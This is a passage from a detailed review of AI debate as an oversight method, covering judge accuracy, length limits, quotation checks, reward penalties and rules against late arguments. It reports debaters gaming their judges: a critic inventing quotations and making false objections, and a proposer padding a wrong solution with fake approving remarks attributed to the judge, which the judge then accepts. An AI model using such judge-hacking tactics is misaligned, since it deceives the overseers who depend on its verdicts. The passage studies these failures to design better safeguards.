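When Khan and colleagues gave several AI judges identical transcripts, the stronger models were more accurate. Weaker judges also had more trouble with long debates. GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate for up to six. The weakened judge in the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, did better with an extra turn.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and his co-authors propose that debate helps only when the judge's ability is above a level that depends on the task. They added three pairings on competition mathematics to the five in their preprint.

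They measure the judge with macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong solutions, which gives the two classes equal weight. Each F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). For wrong solutions, the precision *P* is the share of rejected solutions that are wrong, and the recall *R* is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts every solution has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

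The table shows the judge's macro-F1 after reading only the solution, after the proposer also defended it in a consultancy, and after a full debate:

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
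| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings. But in mathematics, judges did worse with consultancy than with the solution alone, because they too often agreed with a proposer who defended a wrong answer. With the gpt-oss models, debate only brought judges back to the level they reached with the solution alone. Debate noticeably improved on that level in four pairings, all with the more capable judges.

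Julian Michael objected in the comments that macro-F1 could favour debate just because consultancy makes judges accept more solutions. The team responded by reporting ordinary accuracy, which was significantly higher with debate than with consultancy in the same five pairings. The gains were about 11 percentage points for both pairings on logic puzzles, 7.6 for the stronger Qwen pair on code, and 2.5 and 5.0 for the two pairings on mathematics.

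A judge can make good use of a critique even on problems it can rarely solve, so the threshold isn't simply the ability to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, yet it benefited the most from debate. The critic can, for example, point to a square that breaks the proposed rule, and the judge only has to look at that square. Qwen3-4B solved 52% of the programming problems and didn't benefit. The tasks aren't equally hard, so these percentages don't rank the two models.

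In their preprint, Elasky and colleagues give two conditions instead of a threshold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In a review of correct verdicts from debates, the three judges that benefited had checked the solution themselves in 91 to 100% of cases. The other two mostly summarised the arguments, and when they checked, they made elementary arithmetic mistakes.

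Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The results also depend on the prompt, since a simpler one reduced the stronger Qwen pair's gain over consultancy on code from 14.0 to 7.3 points. A developer could still test both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a judge, but a judge that passes might do worse once training has made the critic more persuasive.

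### People and AI models as judges

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues compares human and AI judges. The debates covered ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). For each pair of claims, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true claim and another defended the false one, in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges picked a claim and stated their confidence, then read the debate and picked again.

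The study included 507 people across five experiments. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would achieve, so its improvement is less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply a group of 92 judges, 53 of whom were right after the debate. People guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The results are therefore better evidence that debate corrected some false beliefs than that it made these judges reliable.

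The AI judges took the same test in two ways. In one, they answered from their own knowledge. In the other, a system prompt gave them a true or false general belief about the topic, half of each. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate, with an asterisk for significant changes:

| Judge | Own knowledge | Belief given in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
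| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore overstates the contrast. Three of these five models improved significantly in one of the two tests. The title fits the three small open models better, since they all became less accurate when they judged from their own knowledge. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing.

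People and models also started from different positions. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate could add little and could easily confuse them. Giving them a belief in the prompt brought their starting accuracy close to 50%, but a model that keeps a false belief after the debate may just be following its instructions. When the prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The study doesn't show how a capable model would judge a question if it didn't know the answer and hadn't been told to believe either side.

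### Using several judges

A designer can combine verdicts to reduce the effect of one judge's mistakes. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six human verdicts per question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy with debate rose from 88% to between 95 and 98%. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, taking the majority of several verdicts raised accuracy by about four percentage points. In consultancy, extra votes from the same model slightly lowered it, because voting reinforces a mistake that the judge makes most of the time.

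Carro and colleagues combined some of their human judges' answers into group votes. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when they weighted votes by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate before their final answer did not improve accuracy further.

Discussion did more harm among AI judges. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, a copy that was alone in being right gave up its answer 25.8% of the time, while a copy that was alone in being wrong switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, the pattern reversed: lone correct judges gave up their answer 18.7% of the time, and lone wrong judges switched to the right one 25.8% of the time. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels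 of three, so a designer with money for more verdicts would probably do better to add different models and count their votes separately than to add copies of the same judge.

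## Limits and penalties applied by software

Collecting more verdicts doesn't correct a mistake that all the judges share. AI judges often share a preference for longer arguments, which researchers call verbosity bias. A designer can warn the judge about this bias or use software to keep the arguments short. Software can enforce any rule that needs no judgement, such as a word limit or a ban on invented quotations. Some of these rules make it impossible to deviate from the format, while others allow it but reduce the debater's reward.

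### Longer arguments win more often

Khan and colleagues encountered verbosity bias while trying to make their debaters more persuasive. In one method, a critic model commented on an argument and the debater rewrote it. The rewritten arguments won more debates but were much longer, so the team couldn't tell whether they were better.

The team then held a tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo as the debaters. The team told the debaters to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and their Elo ratings rose markedly with length. Khan and colleagues concluded that the judge preferred long arguments to shorter, more truthful ones. Some of the rise may have been deserved, since a 300-word argument has room for more evidence.

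Human judges don't necessarily want short arguments either. Before the team enforced any word limits, it surveyed 16 of its judges. Nine said longer arguments were easier to judge, and six said length made no difference.

If longer critiques win slightly more votes, training reinforces them, and the next batch is longer still. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues saw the critic's turns grow substantially, and Bob was soon winning on almost all prompts. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the designer restricts the players.

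### Rules that a debater can't break

A character cap is the simplest restriction. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* capped each debater's quotations at 250 characters per round. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could reveal at most 500 characters, or 1.8% of an average story, per round. The cap kept the speeches short and the judge dependent on the debaters.

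Language models don't follow length instructions exactly. When Khan and colleagues asked for a set number of words, Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 70 too many. They settled on asking for 100 words, and the software discarded any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150. Debaters also ignored the word limit when the critic model gave five points of feedback, because they tried to include them all, so the team limited the critic to two points.

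The same team used word limits to make its comparisons fair. Two debaters with up to 150 words each per round could write 900 words over three rounds, and so could a consultant with up to 300 words per round. The judge's better results with debate therefore couldn't come simply from having more to read.

Discarding overlong turns works well in an experiment but is less useful in training, because a discarded turn earns no reward and so the model doesn't learn that it was too long. The software could instead cut every turn off at the limit. This would teach debaters to put their main point first, but it might remove the decisive step from an honest argument.

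Limits on visible text need not restrict how much a debater thinks. In the DeepMind experiment, Bob could reason at any length, and the software removed this reasoning before Alice or the judge saw his turn. He could therefore hide his false starts, unlike the critics of Gould and colleagues.

Software can also hide cues that would let a judge pick the right answer without weighing the arguments. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches. The judge could have used the delay to guess who was lying, so the software showed the judge neither speech until both were submitted. It did this even in later rounds, when the debaters wrote in turn.

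Khan and colleagues found that the text of an argument could also reveal which debater was wrong, because debaters on the wrong side were more likely to mention the feedback they had received from the critic model. The software therefore rejected any argument that contained the word "critique". Without this filter, judges might have scored well by spotting this quirk of the experiment, and a trained debater would soon have learned to hide it.

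### Checking quotations

Quotations are the easiest evidence for software to check. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debaters put tags around each quotation. The software marked a tagged quotation as verified if it exactly matched text in the story, apart from punctuation and capitalization, and as unverified otherwise. It ignored untagged quotations. The team told judges to trust only verified quotations.

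To see how much this helped, Khan and colleagues compared debates containing only quotations, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately with only quotations and least accurately with only arguments, which let debaters lie more easily. This agrees with what Parrish and colleagues found with human judges. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments, which make a debate more natural for people to read.

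An exact match shows that the words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater claims. Dishonest consultants in this experiment often chose genuine quotations that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. In a debate, an opponent can supply the missing passage, so the check works better there than in a consultancy.

AI judges also sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified. Deleting these quotations would solve that problem, but it would also remove an honest quotation with one mistyped word.

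The same check could work without a hidden text. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, Bob won debates partly by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Her solution was in the transcript, so software could have checked the quotations against it. The software would need to recognise different ways of writing the same formula. Bob might also respond by misrepresenting her solution in his own words instead of quoting it.

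### What the DeepMind team charged for

In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues stated the word limit in the prompt and also deducted reward from debaters who exceeded it. They used three automatic penalties:

| Breach | Who could commit it | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A critique or rebuttal over the word limit | Bob, and Alice when she replied | A deduction proportional to the number of extra words |
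| Private reasoning in an invalid format | Both | A reward of −1 replaces the player's total reward |
| No final answer in the required format | Alice | A negative reward replaces her total reward |

The deduction for extra words is a soft penalty, because a debater who goes slightly over the limit keeps most of its reward. The other two penalties are much harsher, because they replace the debater's total reward with −1. The judge's votes give each player between 0 and 1, so this is worse than losing every vote, and a winning argument can't make up for it. If Alice would otherwise have earned 0.75, an invalid format lowers her reward by 1.75.

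Strictness makes sense for these two breaches. The software can't separate what the judge may read from what it may not unless the reasoning is in the right format, and the judge can't decide whether Alice's final answer is correct if she doesn't give one. Without a penalty, she might learn to avoid committing to an answer.

The limit didn't apply to Alice's solution, which could be as long as she liked.

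### How large a charge has to be

Let *r* be Alice's share of the judge's votes, *L* the word limit, *w* the number of words in Bob's critique and *c* the charge per extra word. Bob then earns

1 − *r* − *c* × max(0, *w* − *L*).

Suppose 50 extra words would raise a debater's chance of winning by 0.05. To deter him from writing them, the penalty per word, *c*, must be greater than 0.05/50 = 0.001. At 0.0005 a word, the total penalty would be 0.025, and he would still gain 0.025 overall. At 0.002, the total penalty would be 0.1, and he would lose 0.05 overall.

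A charge that deters one overrun may not deter another. The table gives Bob's reward at three different charges, with invented shares of the vote:

| Words over the limit | Bob's share of the votes | Reward at 0.001 a word | Reward at 0.002 a word | Reward at 0.003 a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
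| 400 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.30 |

With a penalty of 0.001 per word, Bob gains nothing overall from 50 extra words, but he does best by writing 400, because a critique of that length overwhelms the judge. At 0.002, he does best with ten extra words, so the real limit is slightly higher than the stated one. At 0.003, he no longer gains from any of these overruns. The designer can't calculate the right penalty in advance, because it depends on how strongly the judge responds to length. Kenton and colleagues don't report the penalty they used.

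A length penalty that is high enough at the start of training may become too low as Bob learns to use extra words more persuasively. The designer can track how many words critics write and raise the penalty if they regularly exceed the limit.

Unlike a strict cap, a soft penalty on length lets a debater use more space when it needs to. Suppose Bob has found a subtle but genuine flaw, and explaining it takes 50 extra words and raises his share of the votes from 0.3 to 0.7. With a penalty of 0.002 per word, he loses 0.1 and gains 0.4. Under a strict cap, he would have to leave the explanation out. But the soft penalty helps only if extra words make a true objection more persuasive by a larger margin than they do a false one. A judge with a strong verbosity bias may reward both, in which case Bob will accept the penalty to make a longer bluff.

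Michael and colleagues worried that length penalties might lead a losing debater to argue badly to end the debate sooner. This concern applies when each round carries a penalty and the judge can stop the debate at any time. The DeepMind experiment fixed the number of turns and penalized only extra words, so a losing debater could avoid the penalty by being brief and had no reason to argue badly.

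### Who receives the charge

Suppose the judge casts six votes for Alice and two for Bob, so Bob would normally earn 0.25. If he goes 50 words over the limit and the penalty is 0.002 a word, he earns 0.15, and the two rewards add up to 0.90 instead of 1. The game is then no longer constant-sum, so both players can end up worse off.

Suppose Alice and Bob write closing statements simultaneously, and each can add 50 words at a cost of 0.05. If only one of them does, that debater's share of the votes rises from 0.50 to 0.58. The table gives Alice's reward and then Bob's:

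| | Bob keeps to the limit | Bob adds 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps to the limit | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.42, 0.53 |
| Alice adds 50 words | 0.53, 0.42 | 0.45, 0.45 |

Each debater earns more by adding the words, whatever the other does, so both add them and both earn 0.45 instead of 0.50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which couldn't happen in a constant-sum game.

The designer can restore the constant sum by adding each debater's penalty to the opponent's reward. In this example, that changes the rewards but not what the debaters should do. Each would still gain 0.03 by adding the words, and both would end up with 0.50. Neither can affect the size of the other's penalty, so receiving it gives them no reason to write differently.

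When the turns are sequential, crediting one debater's length penalty to the opponent can do harm. In a propose-critique format, Bob reads Alice's solution before writing his critique, so her solution can affect how many words he needs. If she were credited with his penalty, she could gain by writing a long and tangled solution that is hard to criticise briefly. It therefore seems better not to credit the penalty to anyone in this format.

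Penalties also make the rewards harder to interpret. Kenton and colleagues include the penalties in the rewards they report, so a fall in Bob's reward could mean that he is winning fewer votes or writing too much. Recording votes and penalties separately would show which.

### Fifty, 100 and 150 words

Kenton and colleagues trained separate debaters with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. The three runs progressed similarly and reached similar peak accuracy, differing about as much as baseline runs that varied only in random seed. The exact limit therefore doesn't seem to matter much within this range, although one run per limit could easily miss a small effect.

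With a limit of 150 words, Bob, the critic, became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, but Alice's accuracy remained stable. The team didn't report results for any limit between 150 words and no limit, so we don't know how long critiques can be before accuracy collapses. A stronger judge might tolerate longer ones.

A word limit doesn't stop the critic from making false objections. Bob's valid objection about the cubic equation came from the run with a 100-word limit, but in another late debate he made a false one of about the same length. Alice had correctly found the two values of *x* for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence, and Bob claimed she had contradicted herself when she considered the case where the first term is zero. The judge checked the algebra and ruled in her favour. The limit seems to have helped by leaving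 Bob too little room to overwhelm the judge, who could check what he wrote.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits also keep the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth, even when a longer explanation might help the judge. In their blog post, they add that the judge could therefore miss subtle flaws in Alice's solutions. Barnes and colleagues' 250-character limit had a similar effect on honest human debaters.

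This problem could grow during training. Suppose Bob can explain a simple arithmetic mistake in 30 words but needs 300 for a mistake in the structure of a proof. With a 100-word limit, Alice loses reward more reliably for the first kind of mistake than for the second. She might then stop making simple mistakes but keep making ones that take too long to explain. The experiment measured only whether her final answers were correct, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

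Bold type and capitals don't count towards a word limit, so software would need another way to control them. It could remove the bold type before the judge reads the critique. Capitals are harder to convert to lowercase safely, because *E* and *e* may stand for different things in a mathematical argument. Even with both changes, Bob could still use emphatic words, such as "catastrophic", to describe a flaw.

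### A rule that made solutions worse

Kenton and colleagues also tested rules for Alice's solutions in a version of the experiment without a critic. The prompt told her to write her visible solution as numbered steps, each with a limited number of characters, and the software deducted reward if she broke these rules. The team hoped the judge would find it easier to check one small step at a time.

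Alice's accuracy improved more slowly than in the baseline with no such rule, peaked lower, and then fell faster as she learned to exploit the judge more severely.

The team suspects that following the format left the model less capacity for the mathematics. This is uncertain, because the rule applied only to the visible solution and the researchers didn't study these transcripts in detail. Alternatively, the neatly numbered steps may have made wrong solutions look more careful than they were.

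The result suggests that a format that looks easier to check won't necessarily produce better answers. Numbered steps might still help in a debate, where a critic could use the numbers to direct the judge to a single faulty step. This might also take fewer words than describing where the fault is. The DeepMind experiment seems to be the only published test of length or format penalties in debate training, and it didn't include this combination.

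## Instructing the judge to penalise departures from the format

A designer who wants to stop debaters from saving arguments for the end can put a rule against it in the judge's instructions. Software can count the words in a closing statement, but it can't easily detect whether the argument is new, because that takes a reader who can compare the statement with everything said before it. The rule's effect therefore depends on how well the judge applies it.

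### Stating the full case first

Ethan Elasky suggested a rule of this kind in 2026, in the same discussion of policy debate in which he proposed recursion payments. He offered it for debates in free text:

1. Each side lays out its complete case in its first speech.
2. Any later argument must respond directly to a new development.
3. The designer prompts or trains the judge to enforce this.

The rule would ban the back-stab in PCD-4, where the critic approved the proposal and then condemned it in its last turn. Suppose Alice says that a coat used to cost £100, because its sale price of £80 is 80% of the original. Bob first says that this looks correct, then objects in his last turn that the discount may not have applied to the whole price. The rule would bar this objection because he could have raised it in his first turn. But if Alice claims in her rebuttal that shops always round their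 prices, Bob can attack that claim in his last turn, since he had no earlier chance.

Alice has to follow the rule too. If the proposer speaks last, the rule stops her from leaving a weak step vague and justifying it only when Bob can no longer reply. Elasky also recommends the rule for simultaneous closing speeches, since both sides might otherwise save arguments for them.

Elasky describes a drawback of this rule elsewhere in the discussion. Many of the arguments that debate is supposed to handle are too large for one speech. In the debate about primes below 2⁴⁰, Alice splits one range at a time and could never write out every split at the start. If debaters must state their whole case in their opening speeches, the judge can settle only questions in the class MA, which have proofs short enough to write out in full. Elasky thinks a version of the rule that requires each argument to attack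 the claim currently in dispute might suit recursive debates. Bob then couldn't go back to Alice's original total once they had moved on to the lower half of the range.

A tight word limit also works badly with the rule against raising new flaws after the first critique. If a solution has three flaws and Bob has room to explain only one, he can't raise the other two later. The first critique probably needs a higher word limit than later turns.

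### What counts as new

American policy debate has a simpler rule, under which judges ignore any new argument in a rebuttal. The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), where four teams give eight speeches, has a similar ban for the speeches that close each side's case. WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) explains what the ban covers:

| New argument | Allowed in a closing speech |
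|---|---|
| A new reason to do something | A new explanation or defence of an earlier argument |
| A claim that something new will happen | A new example that supports an earlier argument |
| A new moral claim | Rebuttal |

According to the manual, judges sometimes struggle to tell a new argument from a new rebuttal. In those cases, they should consider whether the claim opens a new issue, or a new way to win an old one, that the other side has little chance to answer. The ban on new arguments is strictest for the last speaker, because nobody can reply. The second-to-last speaker may officially introduce new material, though judges give it little weight.

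The World Schools Debating Championships, a contest for school teams, is also stricter towards the end of a debate. In its training material, it tells judges to treat points that first appear in the short reply speeches as very late, even if they derive from earlier arguments. It allows some leeway, on the principle of "better late than never".

Under WUDC's rules, a new example doesn't make an argument new. An AI judge told only to ignore "new arguments" might apply a different standard, so its prompt needs to define the term. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) used the opposite rule, requiring AI debaters to add something new every turn, and one version of its prompt accepted a new example as enough.

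A trained critic would look for gaps in that definition. It could begin with a vague complaint that several steps lack justification, then use its last turn to make a specific objection and present it as a clarification. It could also present a late objection as a reply to a harmless sentence in the rebuttal. A designer can require the critic to name a specific step in its first critique and say what is wrong with it, but the judge would still have to decide whether the critic makes the same objection in its last turn.

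### Exclusion and forfeiture

Under an exclusion rule, a judge who finds a late argument disregards it and decides on everything else. Under a forfeiture rule, the debater who made the argument loses the debate.

We can use the critic's chances of winning, taken from the discussion of speaking order, to see how well each rule deters the critic from waiting. The critic wins with probability *r* if it raises an objection early and the proposer answers, *u* if it saves the objection for an unanswered last turn, and *b* if it has no objection. The judge detects a late objection and applies the rule with probability *d*.

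Under exclusion, a critic that waits has no objection left if the judge detects it, so its chance of winning is

*db* + (1 − *d*)*u*.

Speaking early is better when this is less than *r*, which means that *d* must be greater than (*u* − *r*)/(*u* − *b*). Under forfeiture, the critic wins only if the judge misses the breach, so its chance is (1 − *d*)*u*, and *d* must be greater than 1 − *r*/*u*. With the earlier invented numbers, the judge has to detect late objections at least this often:

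| | *r* | *u* | *b* | Exclusion | Forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaw | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| False objection | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

False objections are much harder to deter because the critic gains more by saving them for the end. Under exclusion, if the judge catches half of all late objections, the critic raises real flaws early but still saves false ones. If the reward is an average of several votes, as in the DeepMind experiment, *d* is the share of votes in which the judge applies the rule.

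Imperfect enforcement can still help the proposer learn. Suppose, as before, that the critic finds the flaw in every wrong proposal and can invent an objection to every right one. The table shows how many percentage points more often a right proposal wins than a wrong one:

| Chance of detection | Exclusion | Forfeiture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 26 | 34 |
| 0.6 | 34 | 40 |
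| 0.8 | 40 | 40 |

At 0.1, both rules do slightly more harm than good. The critic still waits to speak, and the judge sometimes disregards a real flaw. The proposer would get 40, the best possible figure, if the critic always spoke early.

Neither rule stops the critic from bluffing, because an early false objection still wins 30% of the time, compared with 20% for no objection. At most, the rules move the bluff to a turn that the proposer can answer.

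### Wrongful findings

These figures assume that the judge never finds a breach where there is none. But a critic that raises a real flaw early will usually return to it in its last turn, and the judge may mistake the new explanation for a new argument. Suppose this happens 20% of the time. Under forfeiture, the critic's chance of winning falls from 70% to 56%, and more wrong proposals are rewarded because the judge misapplied the rule. Exclusion does less damage, because the judge still considers the first critique. If that critique alone wins 60% of the time, the critic's overall chance of winning is 68%.

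Wrongful findings also weaken the deterrent, since a critic that follows the rule may lose anyway. With the same 20% error rate, forfeiture deters late false objections only if the judge detects at least 60% of them, compared with 50% if there were no wrongful findings. For late objections that raise a real flaw, the threshold rises from 13% to 30%.

A judge can correctly find that an objection came late and still reach the wrong verdict. Suppose the critic honestly misses a flaw until its last turn, and the judge detects 80% of late objections. With no rule against late objections, raising the flaw would win 80% of the time. Excluding the objections that the judge detects reduces this to 32%, and making the critic forfeit reduces it to 16%. Under forfeiture, raising the flaw is therefore worse for the critic than staying silent, which wins 20% of the time. If the critic stays silent, a developer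 using debate as a training reward would be rewarding an answer that the critic had just recognised as wrong.

### Accusing the opponent

A judge may detect more breaches if the opponent can point them out. WSDC's training material says that if the opposition introduces substantially new material in its consecutive closing speeches, the proposition should be able to point this out to the judge. PCD-4 has no turn for this, because the critic speaks last. The designer would have to give the proposer a short extra turn, perhaps limited to naming the passage it considers new.

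That turn would also allow false accusations. Suppose the critic raised its objection early, but the proposer accuses it of lateness anyway and convinces the judge 20% of the time. If the penalty is forfeiture, a proposer with a wrong solution raises its chance of winning from 30% to 44%. A proposer with a correct solution gains less, from 70% to 76%, because it was already likely to win. The advantage of being right therefore shrinks from 40 percentage points to 32.

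A false accusation gains much less under exclusion. If the judge still considers the first critique, which wins 60% of the time, the accusation raises the wrong proposal's chance of winning by only two percentage points.

The designer could also penalise failed accusations. In this example, with a penalty of 0.2, a false accuser would lose 0.16 on average, slightly more than the 0.14 it gains. But if the judge often fails to recognise genuine breaches, the penalty would discourage honest complaints too.

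### How debating leagues divide the penalties

WUDC judges give no credit for a new argument in the last speech but don't penalise the team any further. Speeches last seven minutes, and speakers then have about 15 seconds to finish a sentence or wrap up. Judges disregard anything after that, again without a further penalty. Under the manual, no single fault automatically puts a team in last place, because another team could commit the same fault and also do something worse.

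Some leagues do use forfeits, but for different offences. In the United States, NCFCA's *Debate Penalty Addendum* (2024) gives the example of a competitor who loses a round for looking up evidence on her phone during preparation time. The National Speech & Debate Association's *District Tournament Operations Manual* (2014) allows officials to disqualify a debater who seriously distorts evidence or uses evidence that doesn't exist. In both cases, officials have something to check, such as the phone or the original source.

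Officials also follow a procedure before they impose these penalties. The National Speech & Debate Association's rules allow disqualification only after due process. Stoa's *Tournament Time*, a page of rules for another American league, lets competitors present evidence and entitles them to a clear explanation of the decision. The league's officials can overrule the judges' ballots, whether or not the judges noticed the breach.

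The same division seems sensible for AI debate. A designer could use forfeiture for violations that software can check, such as an invented quotation, and exclusion for late arguments, because deciding whether an argument is new takes interpretation. A separate model could identify the new passages, and software could delete them before the judge reads the debate, so the judge wouldn't have to disregard an argument it had just read. The separate model could still make mistakes, and critics would learn to exploit them, but its decisions would be easier to measure than ones the judge made as part of its verdict.

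### The instructions in the DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues already gave their judge some rules like this in the 2026 experiment. They used a separate prompt for each protocol: A (Alice's solution alone), AB (the solution and Bob's critique) and ABA (the solution, the critique and Alice's rebuttal).

| Instruction to the judge | Protocols | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decide only whether Alice's original answer is correct | All three | Exclusion, if she changes her answer later |
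| Ignore persuasive language | All three | Exclusion of style |
| Ignore the order of arguments, such as who spoke last | ABA | Exclusion of a cue |
| Reject a solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it | All three | Forfeiture |

The instruction about order tells the judge to give no extra weight to a statement for being last. A strong new point in Alice's rebuttal could still count in her favour. Protocol AB doesn't have this instruction, even though Bob always speaks last in it.

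The rule about advanced results is stricter. Alice may use standard facts from undergraduate mathematics, but the judge must treat her solution as incorrect if she cites anything more advanced without a complete proof. This can conflict with the main instruction, under which Alice wins if her original final answer is right. If she reaches the right answer by citing an advanced theorem without proving it, the judge has grounds for either verdict.

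Alice's standard prompt doesn't mention this rule, so she could learn it only by losing votes. A version of the prompt that told her to give wrong answers did include it. Bob could also accuse Alice of breaking the rule, since the judge decides whether a result is standard or advanced. During training, Bob learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which convinced the judge. The rule may have encouraged these complaints, though they also exposed real gaps.

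The prompts for AB and ABA warn the judge that Bob has instructions to find flaws even in a correct solution. The "Honest Broker" prompt gave him no such instructions, though the warning became a fair description of how he behaved after training.

In an example from late in protocol A, the judge failed to apply the instruction about persuasive language. The question was about a boss who puts letters numbered 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and a secretary who always types the top one. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8, and the debaters had to say how many orders are possible for typing the remaining letters. Alice answered 2⁷ = 128, since each of the first seven letters may or may not be left. She assumed that letter 9 always came next.

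In fact, the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters are left, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the total is

Σ C(7, *k*)(*k* + 2) = 704,

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose the *k* letters. Alice padded her solution with approving comments in the voices of Bob and the judge, including "The logic is sound" and "Easy win". The judge accepted 128.

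The instruction clearly wasn't enough in that debate, but the judge might have made more mistakes without it. Kenton and colleagues don't report any runs that remove one instruction at a time, so we can't tell from their results what any of these rules contributed.

### Fining a critic for a false objection

A rule against late arguments does not penalise early bluffs. Wells and colleagues suggest a fine for objections that the proposer exposes as spurious, which would cover early bluffs too. Forfeiture can take away only what the critic would have won, which may be very little if the proposal is correct, whereas a fine can make bluffing worse for the critic than losing.

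Suppose the proposer exposes half of all false objections, and one time in ten it wrongly convinces the judge that a real objection is spurious. The critic expects these rewards for raising an objection early:

| Fine | False objection | Real objection | How sure the critic must be before objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.70 | It always objects |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 25% |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 50% |

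The reward for staying silent is 0.20, so either fine deters a critic that knows its objection is false. The last column concerns a critic that isn't sure. If it thinks there is a 40% chance it has found a real flaw, it objects when the fine is 0.5 but stays silent when the fine is 1. A large fine could therefore suppress objections to subtle errors, which are the hardest to be sure about and the ones a weak judge most needs help with.

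Results also depend on the judge recognising a bluff. If the proposer can expose only one false objection in ten, a penalty of 0.5 leaves an early bluff worth 0.25, which is still better than staying silent.

Fines also need to be combined with a ban on late arguments or a final reply from the proposer. In PCD-4, nobody can answer the critic's closing statement, so a late bluff would still be worth 0.60 and the fine would give the critic another reason to wait.

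### What happened to the rules of human debate

Competitive debaters have long adapted to their judges, sometimes in ways that make debates worse. In American policy debate, many speakers reach about 300 words a minute to fit more arguments into their time. David Africa, who has won and judged major tournaments, says speakers talk very fast and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward it. He reports seeing something similar in a few of his own AI debate experiments.

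Elasky was a highly ranked competitor in Lincoln–Douglas, a one-on-one format. He says policy and Lincoln–Douglas debate, which have faced the most competitive pressure, have degenerated into games with hardly any fixed rules beyond two sides, speech times and a topic announced in advance. The debaters often don't even argue about the topic.

Arguing about the rules has also become a way to win. In policy debate, a team can argue "topicality", claiming that the other side should lose because its plan falls outside the set topic. This kind of forfeiture rule gives a team a chance to win without showing that the plan is bad. A debate AI could learn the same tactic if its judge ruled on lateness and relevance.

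The former debater who recommended policy debate as a model agrees that many of these arguments are ridiculous, but replies that AI debaters are already gaming simpler formats and that human debate has had decades to develop countermeasures. Court proceedings have comparable rules, and a failure can be a reason to refine a rule instead of abandoning it. The debater later wondered whether human formats had advanced far enough and whether there was more to learn from these imperfect games.

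A frozen AI judge won't start to share the tastes of whoever has been winning, which is one cause of the drift in human debate. But its weaknesses also stay fixed, and debaters can search for them over many thousands of training debates. If the judge fails to penalise a late argument that begins with "as Alice's rebuttal confirms", a critic only has to discover this phrase once for training to reinforce it. The designer can update the prompt, but only after noticing the trick.

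### Whether AI judges can apply these rules

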